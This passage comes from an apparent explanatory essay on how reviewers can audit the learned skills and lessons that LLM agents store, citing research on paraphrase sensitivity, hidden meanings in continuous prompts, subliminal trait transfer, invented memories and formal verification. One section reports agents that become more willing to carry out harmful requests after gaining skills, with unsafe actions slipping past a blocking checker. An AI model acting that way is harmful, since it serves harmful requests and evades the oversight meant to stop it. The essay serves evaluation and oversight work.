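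In other settings, the damage from rewording grew more steadily. Feng and colleagues found that it increased significantly during training in four of the six settings. They attribute this to the weights adapting to the exact text they are trained with.

### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

All of this depends on the synonymous rewrites keeping the meaning of the originals. The automatic checks in CODA cover the length of each rewrite and which fields changed, but not its meaning. For the SkillRL and ReSkill settings, Feng and colleagues therefore had two language models compare all 190 reworded skills with the originals. They mixed in 20 pairs of identical texts and 40 pairs in which the meaning had changed, and didn't tell the models which were which.

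Both models rated all 190 rewrites as equivalent and classified the other pairs correctly. One was GPT-4o, which had written the rewrites, but the other came from a different company. A person rechecked 95 of the rewrites and found no change in meaning. The three largest losses from rewording all occurred in settings that this check covered, so mistakes by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain them. However, the pairs with changed meanings were easy to spot because they lacked a step or gave wrong advice, so they don't show that the models would have detected a subtle change.

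One published example shows what the judges might have missed. An ALFWorld skill included an instruction to "take" a needed object as soon as it was within reach, and the rewrite changed "take" to "grab". The two words mean the same in ordinary English, but "take" is also the command the agent has to type in ALFWorld. The prompt for the rewrites included a list of such terms to preserve, but this one seems to have been overlooked.

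A new employee who had to type commands into the same system might also do worse if the advice said "grab" instead of the command's name. The original text gave advice and also showed the agent the right command names, but the judges compared only the advice. Some of the damage from rewording may come from losing those names. A reader can learn to look for command names, but she has no similar way to spot a phrase that matters only because the model's weights happened to adapt to it.

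### What the proof assumes

Feng and colleagues also offer a proof, which they call Proposition 1, that no rewrite can improve an agent of this kind. Let J(θ, M) be the success rate of an agent with weights θ and skills M. When training ends, the agent has weights θ\* and skills M\*. The argument has three steps:

1. The system keeps whichever skills work best with the final weights. So J(θ\*, M\*) ≥ J(θ\*, M) for every set of skills M among the candidates it considered.
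2. The candidates include every rewrite M′ in the family under study.
3. Therefore J(θ\*, M\*) ≥ J(θ\*, M′) for every such rewrite.

The first two steps are assumptions that together already imply the conclusion. They amount to assuming that the system tried every rewrite and kept the best text. Real systems try far fewer rewrites, and Feng and colleagues call the assumptions idealisations.

The proposition also doesn't imply that rewording lowers the success rate. An agent unaffected by wording would satisfy it, because every rewrite would give the same success rate. The proof doesn't depend on the weights having been trained, so it would also apply to a frozen model whose skills someone had chosen in this way.

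None of the 18 combinations of rewrite and setting improved success by more than chance variation, which agrees with the prediction. But only the six with synonymous rewrites really test it, because the other 12 used incomplete or misleading rewrites, which nobody would expect to help.

A toy model in the same work says more about how an agent could come to rely on wording. Suppose the agent has to choose between two equally likely answers and has two clues, one from the meaning of its guidance and one from the wording. Let a and b be the squared strengths of these clues, and let N(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If training has given each clue the best possible weight, then

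accuracy with the original text = N(√(a + b))

accuracy after rewording = N(a / √(a + b))

The second formula applies when rewording destroys the wording clue but the agent still looks for it. With a = 1 and no wording clue, accuracy is 84%. If the wording clue is as strong as the meaning clue (b = 1), accuracy rises to 92% on the agent's own text but falls to 76% after rewording, eight points below an agent that never used the wording.

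### Whether frozen models are as sensitive

Most agents with written guidance are frozen models, whose weights can't adapt to the text in this way. The closest comparison in CODA is SkillRL at the very start of training. At that point, replacing words in the skills with synonyms didn't lower the success rate. On ALFWorld it was 5.2% with the original skills and 5.7% with the reworded ones, and on WebShop it was 19.2% with the original skills and 25.3% with the reworded ones.

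The skills weren't helping the untrained model, which completed 21.7% of ALFWorld tasks without them, so rewording them couldn't remove any benefit. These results are therefore weak evidence of how rewording affects a frozen agent that does benefit from its skills.

Feng and colleagues also report that the more agents depended on their skills, the more their scores fell when those skills were damaged. Across 32 points in the training of the two SkillRL agents, the loss from removing all the skills correlated strongly with the average loss from damaging them (0.82). If dependence explains the larger losses, a frozen agent that relied heavily on its playbook could be sensitive to wording too. But both losses are measured from the same score, so random errors in that score would by themselves produce some correlation.

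The toy model suggests one way a frozen agent could become sensitive to wording. Suppose its weights never change and give equal importance to both clues. Accuracy is 76% when the wording carries no information. If someone keeps trying different wordings and selects the ones that score best, accuracy could reach 92%, because the text has been fitted to the weights. A rewrite would bring accuracy back to 76%. Methods that test many versions of a prompt and keep the one with the best score select wording in this way. ExpeL's votes don't, because they record whether a model agrees with a lesson.

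There is little direct evidence on skills in a prompt. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes a method that converts written skills into small additions to a model's weights, and compares it with an agent that reads the same skills in its prompt. Paraphrasing the skills lowered that agent's success on ALFWorld from 52.9% to 50.7%, a difference of three tasks if the test used the usual 140.

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports somewhat larger losses. A small model passed 26.7% of runs with no skill, 42.5% with the original skill, 37.5% with a plain-text rewrite and 29.2% with a more structured rewrite. With only 40 tasks, the margins of error are wide and overlap. The rewrites were also meant to shorten the skills, so they may have left out something useful.

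Studies of ordinary prompts differ on how much wording matters. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on science questions after rewording. It suggests the models may have partly memorised the original questions. A frozen model can't have memorised lessons that an agent wrote after the model's training, so rewording those lessons might not cause the same loss.

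Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. Some scoring programs, for example, mark a correct answer wrong unless it uses one exact phrase. The team argues that current models are more robust than researchers had believed.

A frozen model will probably follow most paraphrases of a clear instruction as it would the original, but a developer would be unwise to assume this for a particular playbook. For the payments agent, a researcher could write five versions of "Confirm the recipient before sending a payment" and have other people check that they keep its meaning. She would run the agent several times with the original and with each version, and compare its actions as well as its success rate. If rewording the instruction changes these no more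 than rerunning the original does, the exact wording probably doesn't matter.

The officer still wouldn't know from this what the agent takes "confirm" to mean. To find out, the researcher could also test two entries with more precise wording, one telling the agent to ask the customer and the other to look for the name in an address book. These should lead to different actions. If the original entry leads to the same actions as the address-book version, the officer has misunderstood her agent, even though the agent treats all five paraphrases alike.

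### Prompts that only look like words

Some prompts have no human-readable meaning. Instead of writing words, developers can freeze a model's weights and directly train the embeddings, which are the vectors that would represent words inside the model. The result is called a *continuous prompt*. To translate such a prompt into text, a researcher can replace each vector with the token whose vector is nearest.

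Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this translation can be worthless. They trained continuous prompts for five tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and used 62 texts that had nothing to do with those tasks. For each text, the training minimised

loss on the task + γ × distance from the vectors of the chosen text

where γ sets how strongly the training pulls the prompt towards that text. The prompts came out almost as good as unrestricted ones, losing only 0.6% to 2.3% of their accuracy on average, and their translations matched the chosen texts nearly word for word. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy while its translation was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

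A prompt's translation can differ from what the prompt does because each token has only one vector, while infinitely many other vectors lie nearer to that token than to any other. The translation turns all of them into the same word, but they can affect the model very differently. Prompts whose translations described the real task worked no better than those that translated into irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could use a harmless translation to hide what a prompt does, for instance in a system that ranks job applicants.

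Ordinary written guidance doesn't have this problem. The model receives the tokens in the file, and each token always has the same vector, so converting the words to numbers can't add or change anything. The problem could return if a developer stores lessons as vectors or weights and shows the reviewer a text version. With a method like *LatentSkill*'s, a person can still read the original skill, but the agent acts on the converted version, which may differ from the text.

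### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Training on text can also change a model in ways that no reader of the text could detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything other than numbers, and a second model, the student, trains on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers cats, although the word never appeared in its training data.

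Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the models they tested, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

The effect also depended on the text around the numbers. In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves, and the student trained with a standard instruction that introduced it as Qwen. With the same instruction in the test, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. When the instruction called the student ChatGPT, the figure was 19.9%, and with no instruction it was 12.9%. These results may not explain the effect that Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

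The student model acquired the preference through training on the numbers, which changed its weights. The experiments therefore don't show that a frozen model would acquire it by reading the same numbers in its prompt. So far, subliminal learning is worth investigating but not a major concern for agents that receive guidance only through their prompts.

This effect matters more if a developer later trains a model on an agent's writing, such as its playbook or trajectories. A reviewer could approve every entry and still not know what the training would pass on. Rewording the text with a different model first might help, because it would replace many of the original tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier research removed the effect by excluding from training the tokens that the teacher and student models would have predicted differently. The developer would still have to test the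 newly trained model to find out whether the trait was gone.

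## Whether the guidance is correct and safe to follow

An agent can follow a playbook entry exactly as the compliance officer understands it and still do the wrong thing if the entry is bad advice. A reviewer can check the advice by comparing the entry with the trajectories it came from, asking an expert in the field to judge it, or testing whether it helps on tasks the agent hasn't seen.

A lesson can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a payments agent has learned "Send payments before noon" from ten trajectories in which morning payments went through and afternoon payments failed. The trajectories support the lesson, but an expert who knows that the bank's system was down on those afternoons would reject it. In a trial, the lesson might make no difference, since payments normally go through at any hour.

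### Whether the trajectories support a lesson

A model that writes lessons can invent things. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, measured invention in systems that store facts about their users. They generated long conversations between 20 simulated users and an assistant, and listed the facts a memory system should store from each one. GPT-4o then compared the stored memories with the list and scored them:

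accuracy = total score of the stored memories / number of stored memories

recall = listed facts stored correctly / number of listed facts

The conversations also contained details meant to mislead the memory system. In one example, the assistant mentions a user's friends "Linda and Mark", the user replies with the names Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stores the name Mark.

No system had an accuracy above 62%, though this doesn't mean that 38% of memories were invented. Mem0's memories that matched a listed fact scored 86% on average, and by my simplest calculation the rest scored about 14%, so most of the loss came from memories that matched nothing on the list. MemOS had the best recall on the shorter conversations, at 74%, but it ignored only 45% of the traps. Memobase ignored 81% of the traps but stored only 15% of the listed facts. Outdated memories were also common, because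 five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates when a user's circumstances changed.

These figures come from conversations, so they don't show how often agents invent lessons. A reviewer can check a friend's name against what the user said, but a lesson usually makes a claim about cause, which is harder to check. A reviewer could still use the same method, splitting each lesson into separate claims and looking for each one in the trajectories. In the reflection about the mug and the desk lamp, the reviewer would find that the log supports the lamp's location but not the advice about order.

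To check a claim about cause, a reviewer needs trajectories that differ in the supposed cause. ExpeL's pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task help, although two attempts usually differ in several ways at once.

### What an expert can judge

An expert can catch a false statement or a dangerous instruction that the trajectories happen to support. It is much harder to judge from the text whether a lesson will help a particular agent.

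Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills with its tasks, on nine combinations of model and software. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills raised the success rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. Chance probably accounts for some of these reversals, but the trajectories also suggest that a recommended procedure can hinder an agent that struggles to carry it out. An expert therefore can't fully judge a skill without knowing which agent will use it.

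Comparing skills with the requirements of the task may help in choosing one. Cheng and colleagues broke tasks and skills into basic operations, then ranked the skills by how well they supported the operations each task needed. Runs using the top-ranked skill succeeded 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than runs using the skill ranked first for relevance. With 69 runs per combination, that is three or four extra successes, so the advantage is uncertain.

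In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.5, review each new skill before an agent on WebShop could store it, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved skills to an agent that normally worked without stored skills, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. As with their AppWorld test, they couldn't estimate the uncertainty. If the pattern is real, even a careful reviewer's approval of a skill applies only to the agent it was reviewed for.

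### What a single lesson is worth

A trial measures a lesson's value directly:

value of lesson ℓ = S(M) − S(M without ℓ)

S is the success rate on tasks the agent didn't learn from, and M is the whole body of guidance. Cheng and colleagues instead compare an agent that has a skill with one that has none. Their comparison shows whether the skill helps by itself, while the formula above shows how much the success rate would drop if someone deleted one entry.

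Removing lessons one at a time can hide the value of lessons that overlap. In the ExpeL list, the pan lesson and two others all advised searching the likeliest places first. Removing any one of them might change nothing, so each would have a value of zero, even if removing all three made the agent perform much worse. A developer should therefore test related lessons as a group before deleting them.

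The larger problem is cost. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with all its guidance and on 45% without one lesson. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from p₁ = 0.50 to p₂ = 0.45 takes about 1,560 runs per condition (7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025), or 3,120 in total. The calculation uses 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

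Testing each of ExpeL's 20 lessons this way would take 21 × 1,560, or nearly 33,000, runs, even if a researcher reused the runs with the full list for every test. If none of the lessons mattered, she should still expect about one to seem to matter by chance.

She can reduce the cost by pairing the runs, so that the agent attempts each task once with the lesson and once without it. Some tasks are easy enough to succeed either way and others are hard enough to fail either way. Pairing removes these differences in difficulty from the comparison. If d is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, the number of tasks needed is about

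n = 7.85 × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Share of tasks whose outcome changes | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as with independent runs | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 25% | 780 | 1,560 |
| 15% | 460 | 930 |

A share of 15% is plausible for a fairly consistent agent. When Feng and colleagues reran tasks with identical skills, only 6% to 8% of the tasks changed outcome.

Testing only tasks where the lesson applies can reduce the number of runs even further. If the lesson affects only a tenth of tasks, a five-point fall overall means a 50-point fall on that tenth. By the first formula, about a dozen runs per condition would detect a fall from 75% to 25%, although the approximation is rough with so few runs. The researcher would have to know in advance where the lesson applies, and could miss harm elsewhere.

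### Why a helpful count is weak evidence

Counting helpful and harmful uses takes much less effort, because a system can do it during ordinary work. But ACE's counters depend on the agent's own judgment, and Hu and colleagues found that models are poor at telling which skills changed their answers.

Counting outcomes instead of opinions avoids this problem but not the lack of a comparison. Wang and colleagues tested a version of a method called AutoRefine, which scores each skill by

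score = (successes with the skill in the prompt / times in the prompt) × log(1 + times in the prompt)

Every two rounds, the program deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that have been in the prompt at least three times.

Suppose one skill appears in 100 easy tasks and has no effect, and the agent succeeds on 90 of them. Another appears in 100 hard tasks and raises successes from 10 to 40. The formula doesn't account for how the agent would have done without each skill, so the useless skill scores 4.15 and the useful one scores 1.85. The program would therefore delete the useful one first.

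Compared with an agent that simply stored its lessons, AutoRefine did better in one of six settings, equally well in another and worse in four. The two also retrieve and write skills differently, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning caused the worse results.

### Relevant skills that cause failures

Even skills that people have chosen carefully can do harm. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills supplied with SkillsBench raised success on average but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks.

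To find out how this happens, Dong and colleagues ran tasks from SkillsBench and *SWE-Skills-Bench* with Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original skills and up to five similar ones from public websites. They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but completed with another skill or with none. After discarding duplicates and doubtful cases, they read the rest and attributed 125 failures to a skill:

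| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out a requirement incorrectly | 46 | 36.8% |
| It left out a requirement | 36 | 28.8% |
| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 | 19.2% |
| It used software or settings that didn't match the test environment | 13 | 10.4% |
| It spent too long on procedure to finish | 4 | 3.2% |
| The skill didn't apply to the task | 2 | 1.6% |

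These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often skills fail. It is also uncertain whether the skills caused these failures. Each comparison used single runs, and an agent can fail by chance. In 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run used a different skill rather than no skill. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues gave priority to the one with no skill, so in many of those 87 cases the agent had probably failed without a skill too. In such cases, the skill may have been less helpful than the other skill without making the agent worse than it was with none.

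A reviewer who looked for irrelevant skills would have caught at most two of these failures. The others came from skills on the right topic, and the fault was often visible only when the skill was compared with the task. In one case, the task required a program with adjustable settings for both document search and the language model. The skill's example contained nothing false, but it showed only the search settings, and the agent copied it and left out the model settings. A reviewer who had seen the task could have noticed the gap, but skills are meant to be reused on tasks nobody has seen yet.

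Dong and colleagues advise authors to separate requirements from examples and defaults, so that the agent doesn't treat an example as the whole job. A reviewer can check for this separation without knowing the task.

She would also have a better chance of spotting wasteful skills. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more tokens and more time than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive checking after the main work was done. The length of the skill itself caused another 43. Long texts and compulsory checklists are easy to see, although a reviewer may well regard a long checklist as a sign of quality.

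Finding the cause after a failure is easier. SkillTriage, a tool that Dong and colleagues built around a language model, compares the two trajectories and classifies the fault. Its classifications matched the researchers' for 111 of the 125 failures and 132 of the 182 wasteful runs. But it starts with cases that people have already confirmed, so these results don't show that it could screen new skills.

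### Errors that create their own evidence

A wrong lesson can also spread to later lessons, which Wang and colleagues call *error reproduction*. The agent reads a faulty lesson and acts on it, the program stores the trajectory, and a model later uses that trajectory to write a new lesson with the same fault.

Suppose the payments agent reads an unnecessary rule, "Wait a day before paying a new recipient". It waits every time, and most payments succeed. A model that extracts lessons from 40 successful trajectories will find a day's wait in all of them and may write the rule again. A reviewer who checks the new lesson against its sources will find 40 cases that support it. She would need trajectories in which the agent paid without waiting to learn that the wait made no difference.

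Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in six settings. They traced each lesson to its *parents*, the earlier lessons that were in the agent's prompt during the trajectories the new lesson came from. They flagged a lesson as suspect if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on those where they didn't. In most settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points.

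This fits error reproduction, but it could have another cause. A lesson about hard tasks will look bad by this measure even if it helps. Trajectories from those tasks will produce more lessons about hard tasks, and these will look bad too. A lesson needed only three retrievals to count, and the published figures don't include the number of lessons in each group. Wang and colleagues accept that the audit can't establish cause.

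Their storage experiment is stronger evidence that keeping lessons can do harm. Both versions of the agent kept their trajectories and used them to write guidance for each new task. One version then discarded this guidance, and the other stored it for later tasks. The table shows success rates on unseen tasks after ten rounds of learning, averaged over three repetitions.

| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
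|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings, and much better for the weaker model. The stored lessons may have reproduced errors, crowded out more useful text, or applied badly to new tasks. Discarding the guidance doesn't fully prevent errors from being repeated, because its effects remain in the trajectories.

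This design would make the compliance officer's job harder. It keeps a growing store of trajectories and generates a new text for each task, so she would have no lasting playbook to approve. She could ask the developer to log each text, but she would usually read it after the agent had acted.

### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

So far, a bad lesson has meant one that makes the agent fail. An agent can also become less safe because its lessons work.

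In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable sequences of steps. The models gained experience only from harmless tasks and were then given harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

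Longer prompts might have caused this by themselves. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed the ReasoningBank lessons and lengthened the general instructions to match. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser:

| Model | No experience | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
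| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the lessons seems to have made the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had changed from safe to unsafe behaviour and concluded that the lessons mainly taught it how to carry on and finish a task. Experience from harmless tasks contains few examples of refusing. When they added refusals to the agent's experience, it behaved more safely but also refused more harmless requests.

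*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with skills. The study ran five models on three benchmarks and measured the unsafe action rate, the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules. On average, harmless skills raised both success on ordinary tasks and the unsafe action rate by 10.3 percentage points.

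In one set of paired runs, 50 of the 151 runs that were safe without skills became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent broke a rule without completing the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

To find out which part of a skill was responsible, Zhang and colleagues removed different sections and tested one model, Qwen3-30B. The table shows the model's unsafe action rates.

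| What the agent read | SafeAgentBench (household) | AgentHarm (online tools) | LPS-Bench (computer use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skill without its procedure | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Skill without its description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Trajectory the skill came from | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Removing the procedures cut the unsafe action rate by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 points. The 7.7-point drop amounts to five of 65 requests, so it could be chance, but the larger two are harder to dismiss. Removing procedures also shortened the text, which might explain part of the effect. Even so, removing them is an unattractive remedy, because Jiang and colleagues attributed most of the effect of skills to their procedures.

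Agents took fewer unsafe actions when given the original trajectories than when given the skills written from them. Condensing experience into clear instructions may therefore make it easier for a person to read but more dangerous for an agent to use, although Zhang and colleagues tested this on only one model.

A reviewer who read these skills line by line would have found no malicious instructions. The skills covered how to do something, such as publish a post or operate an appliance, but not when to avoid doing it. A reviewer could ask when the agent should refuse to follow each procedure, but can't list every harmful request in advance.

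Zhang and colleagues also tested a safeguard that doesn't depend on reading the skills. A checker reviewed each action the agent proposed and could block it. When the agent used skills, the checker cut the unsafe action rate to 44.0%, 6.9% and 20.0% on the three benchmarks, but it also lowered success on ordinary tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Many unsafe actions still got through, and there is no guarantee that a checker of this kind will catch any given one.

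### Skills written by people

Zhang and colleagues compared skills that a model distilled from successful trajectories with skills that experts wrote without running an agent. The figures are average changes, in percentage points, relative to an agent with no skills.

| Source of the skills | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from trajectories | +10.3 | +10.3 |
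| Written by experts | +8.7 | +12.7 |
| Both | +11.4 | +13.0 |

The expert-written skills were no safer and no more useful. This doesn't show that experts write worse skills, because the differences between the sources are small and the skills differed in content as well as authorship. But it does suggest that expert authorship alone isn't a good reason to approve a skill. These experts meant to describe legitimate work, but the agents could apply their procedures to harmful requests just as easily.

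### Whether deleting a lesson removes its effect

The ExpeL and ACE papers say that users can remove a harmful lesson by deleting it, but the lesson can still influence the agent afterward. Another entry may contain the same advice in different words. The agent may also still read trajectories in which it followed the deleted lesson, or later lessons that a model wrote from those trajectories.

Wang and colleagues express this in simple set notation. Let D be the stored lessons that descend from a bad lesson, M the stored trajectories, and R the set of lessons someone deletes. After the deletion,

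D⁺ = D⁻ without R, and M⁺ = M⁻

where the minus and plus signs mean before and after. If R contains only the original lesson, all its descendants remain, and so do all the trajectories. This follows from the definitions and says nothing about how much the remaining text affects the agent. The descendants may be harmless, or the agent may never retrieve them.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about private information. An agent can copy a fact from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile, so deleting the original record leaves the copies. The paper's experiments don't test this, because the facts they removed were in models' weights and had never been in the agents' memory.

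Neither work deletes a lesson and then measures its remaining effect. A researcher could do this with the payments agent by adding an entry that tells it to write "checked" in the reference field of each payment. She would let the agent write new lessons while making a few hundred payments. Then she would delete the entry and count how often the agent still wrote "checked", compared with a copy that had never had the entry. If the habit persisted, she could delete the descendant lessons next, and then the trajectories, to see which had preserved it.

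To find the lessons that came from the bad entry, the officer would need a record of which lessons the agent had read during each trajectory and which trajectories each new lesson came from. An ExpeL list contains neither, but AutoManual's logs would give her a starting point. Without such records, she can delete the bad entry but has to search the rest of the playbook by eye for anything that came from it.

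## Formal verification of learned policies

Neither reading a playbook nor testing an agent can show what the agent will do in every case. A test covers only the cases someone tried, and the agent may act differently in the next one. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, including cases nobody has tried. Researchers have proved properties of some policies that programs learned from experience, although these policies are very different from a language model with a playbook.

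### What a proof needs

A proof about a policy has three ingredients:

- The policy needs exact semantics. Its text or code has to fix the action in every situation and leave nothing to interpretation.
- A model of the environment has to state what each action does to the situation.
- A *specification* has to state the required property precisely enough for a program to test it.

Suppose a cart drives along a track towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, and let v be the distance it covers in one step when it drives. The policy is a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to an action. This one has a single test and two branches:

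if d < 4, brake; otherwise, drive

In the environment model, a cart that brakes stays where it is, and a cart that drives moves from d to d − v. v can change from step to step but always lies between 0 and 3. The specification is that a cart starting anywhere in 0 < d ≤ 10 never reaches the wall, so d stays above 0.

There are infinitely many states in that range, so nobody could test them one at a time. But a proof only has to deal with the two branches:

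1. If d < 4, the cart brakes. Its distance stays at d, which is already above 0.
2. If d ≥ 4, the cart drives. Its new distance is d − v, which is at least 4 − 3 = 1.

Either way, the cart ends the step inside the original range, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the cart never reaches the wall.

If the policy braked only below 2 metres, the second part would fail. A cart at 2.5 metres with v = 3 would end up at −0.5, inside the wall. A case that violates the specification is called a *counterexample*.

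For larger policies, a program called a solver does this work. It takes a set of logical conditions that describe the policy, the environment and a violation of the specification. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, it has found a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved that the policy meets the specification in that environment.

### A neural network that teaches a tree

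Reinforcement learning usually produces neural network policies, which are hard to verify. Decision trees are much easier to verify but hard to train directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that instead trains a tree to imitate a trained network. Many later researchers have built on VIPER or compared their own methods with it.

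The teacher is a network that already performs the task well. It supplies an action for each state s, along with an estimate Q\*(s, a) of the total reward to expect from taking action a there and following the teacher's policy afterwards. V\*(s) is the expected reward when the teacher also chooses the first action. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher acts instead.
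2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the data, giving each state the weight w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s, a).
4. Fit a new decision tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The first step runs the tree because its mistakes lead to states that a good player would never reach, and the tree has to learn what to do there. The weight in the third step is the difference in points between the best and worst actions. If the cart is far from the wall, where driving is worth 100 points and braking is worth 98, the weight is 2. Close to the wall, braking might be worth 100 and driving only 20, so the weight is 80 and the state is 40 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree can't copy its teacher everywhere, and the weights make it more accurate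 in states where a mistake can lose many points.

In experiments with the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 769 nodes (each a test or a final action) to get a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967. This advantage may depend on the setup. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that trees of equal size played the original Atari Pong about equally well with and without the weights. Its trees used a different kind of test, which is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

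### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Size of tree | What they proved | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes, before a repair | The paddle never misses the ball | Simplified game with known rules |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the input don't change the action | Five states |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays close to upright | First ten steps, simplified physics |
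| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3 nodes | The system settles back into balance | Starts very close to balance, approximate physics |

Toy Pong has no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep it in play. The proof resembles the one for the cart. If the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps of starting there, the same argument applies from its new position, and the player never loses.

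The tree played perfectly in ordinary tests, but the solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Tests can easily overlook a fault like this. Even 50 perfect games in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a policy that loses almost 6% of its games.

Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a group of states in which the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added one test at the top of the tree to select a safer action in those states. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also removed the counterexample, but that changes the game, not the policy.

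They couldn't prove anything similar for Atari Pong because they had no model of how the game works. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree chose a different action. The inputs here were numbers such as the ball's position and speed, not the pixels on the screen. A policy π is robust at a state s₀ if

π(s) = π(s₀) for every state s in which no number differs from s₀ by more than ε

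The largest such ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five random states. This result is much weaker than the one for toy Pong, because a policy that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust but would still lose.

In cart-pole, a cart has to move so that the pole standing on it doesn't fall over. A decision tree with a single test got a perfect score. The proof that the pole stays near upright covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the second cart-pole result, the researchers trained a new tree with a teacher from control theory, because neither the first tree nor its teacher was stable enough.

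### The proof covers the tree, not the network

The counterexample in toy Pong did not affect the neural network that the tree was trained to imitate. Bastani and colleagues write that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other counterexamples. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so a developer has to run the tree instead of the network to benefit from the guarantee.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes decision trees that reproduced the decisions of a team of neural networks with 97.9% fidelity. A verification program called PRISM then checked safety properties of the trees. In simulations, the original networks' results stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the verified results. This is good evidence that the networks behave like the trees, but it isn't a proof because it comes from sampling.

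Small differences also add up over a long task. If a tree and a network agree on 97.9% of decisions, and disagreements occur independently, the chance that they agree on 100 decisions in a row is 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 12%. Many disagreements may be harmless, but one at the wrong moment could cause the accident that the proof rules out for the tree.

### A tree can be verifiable but unreadable

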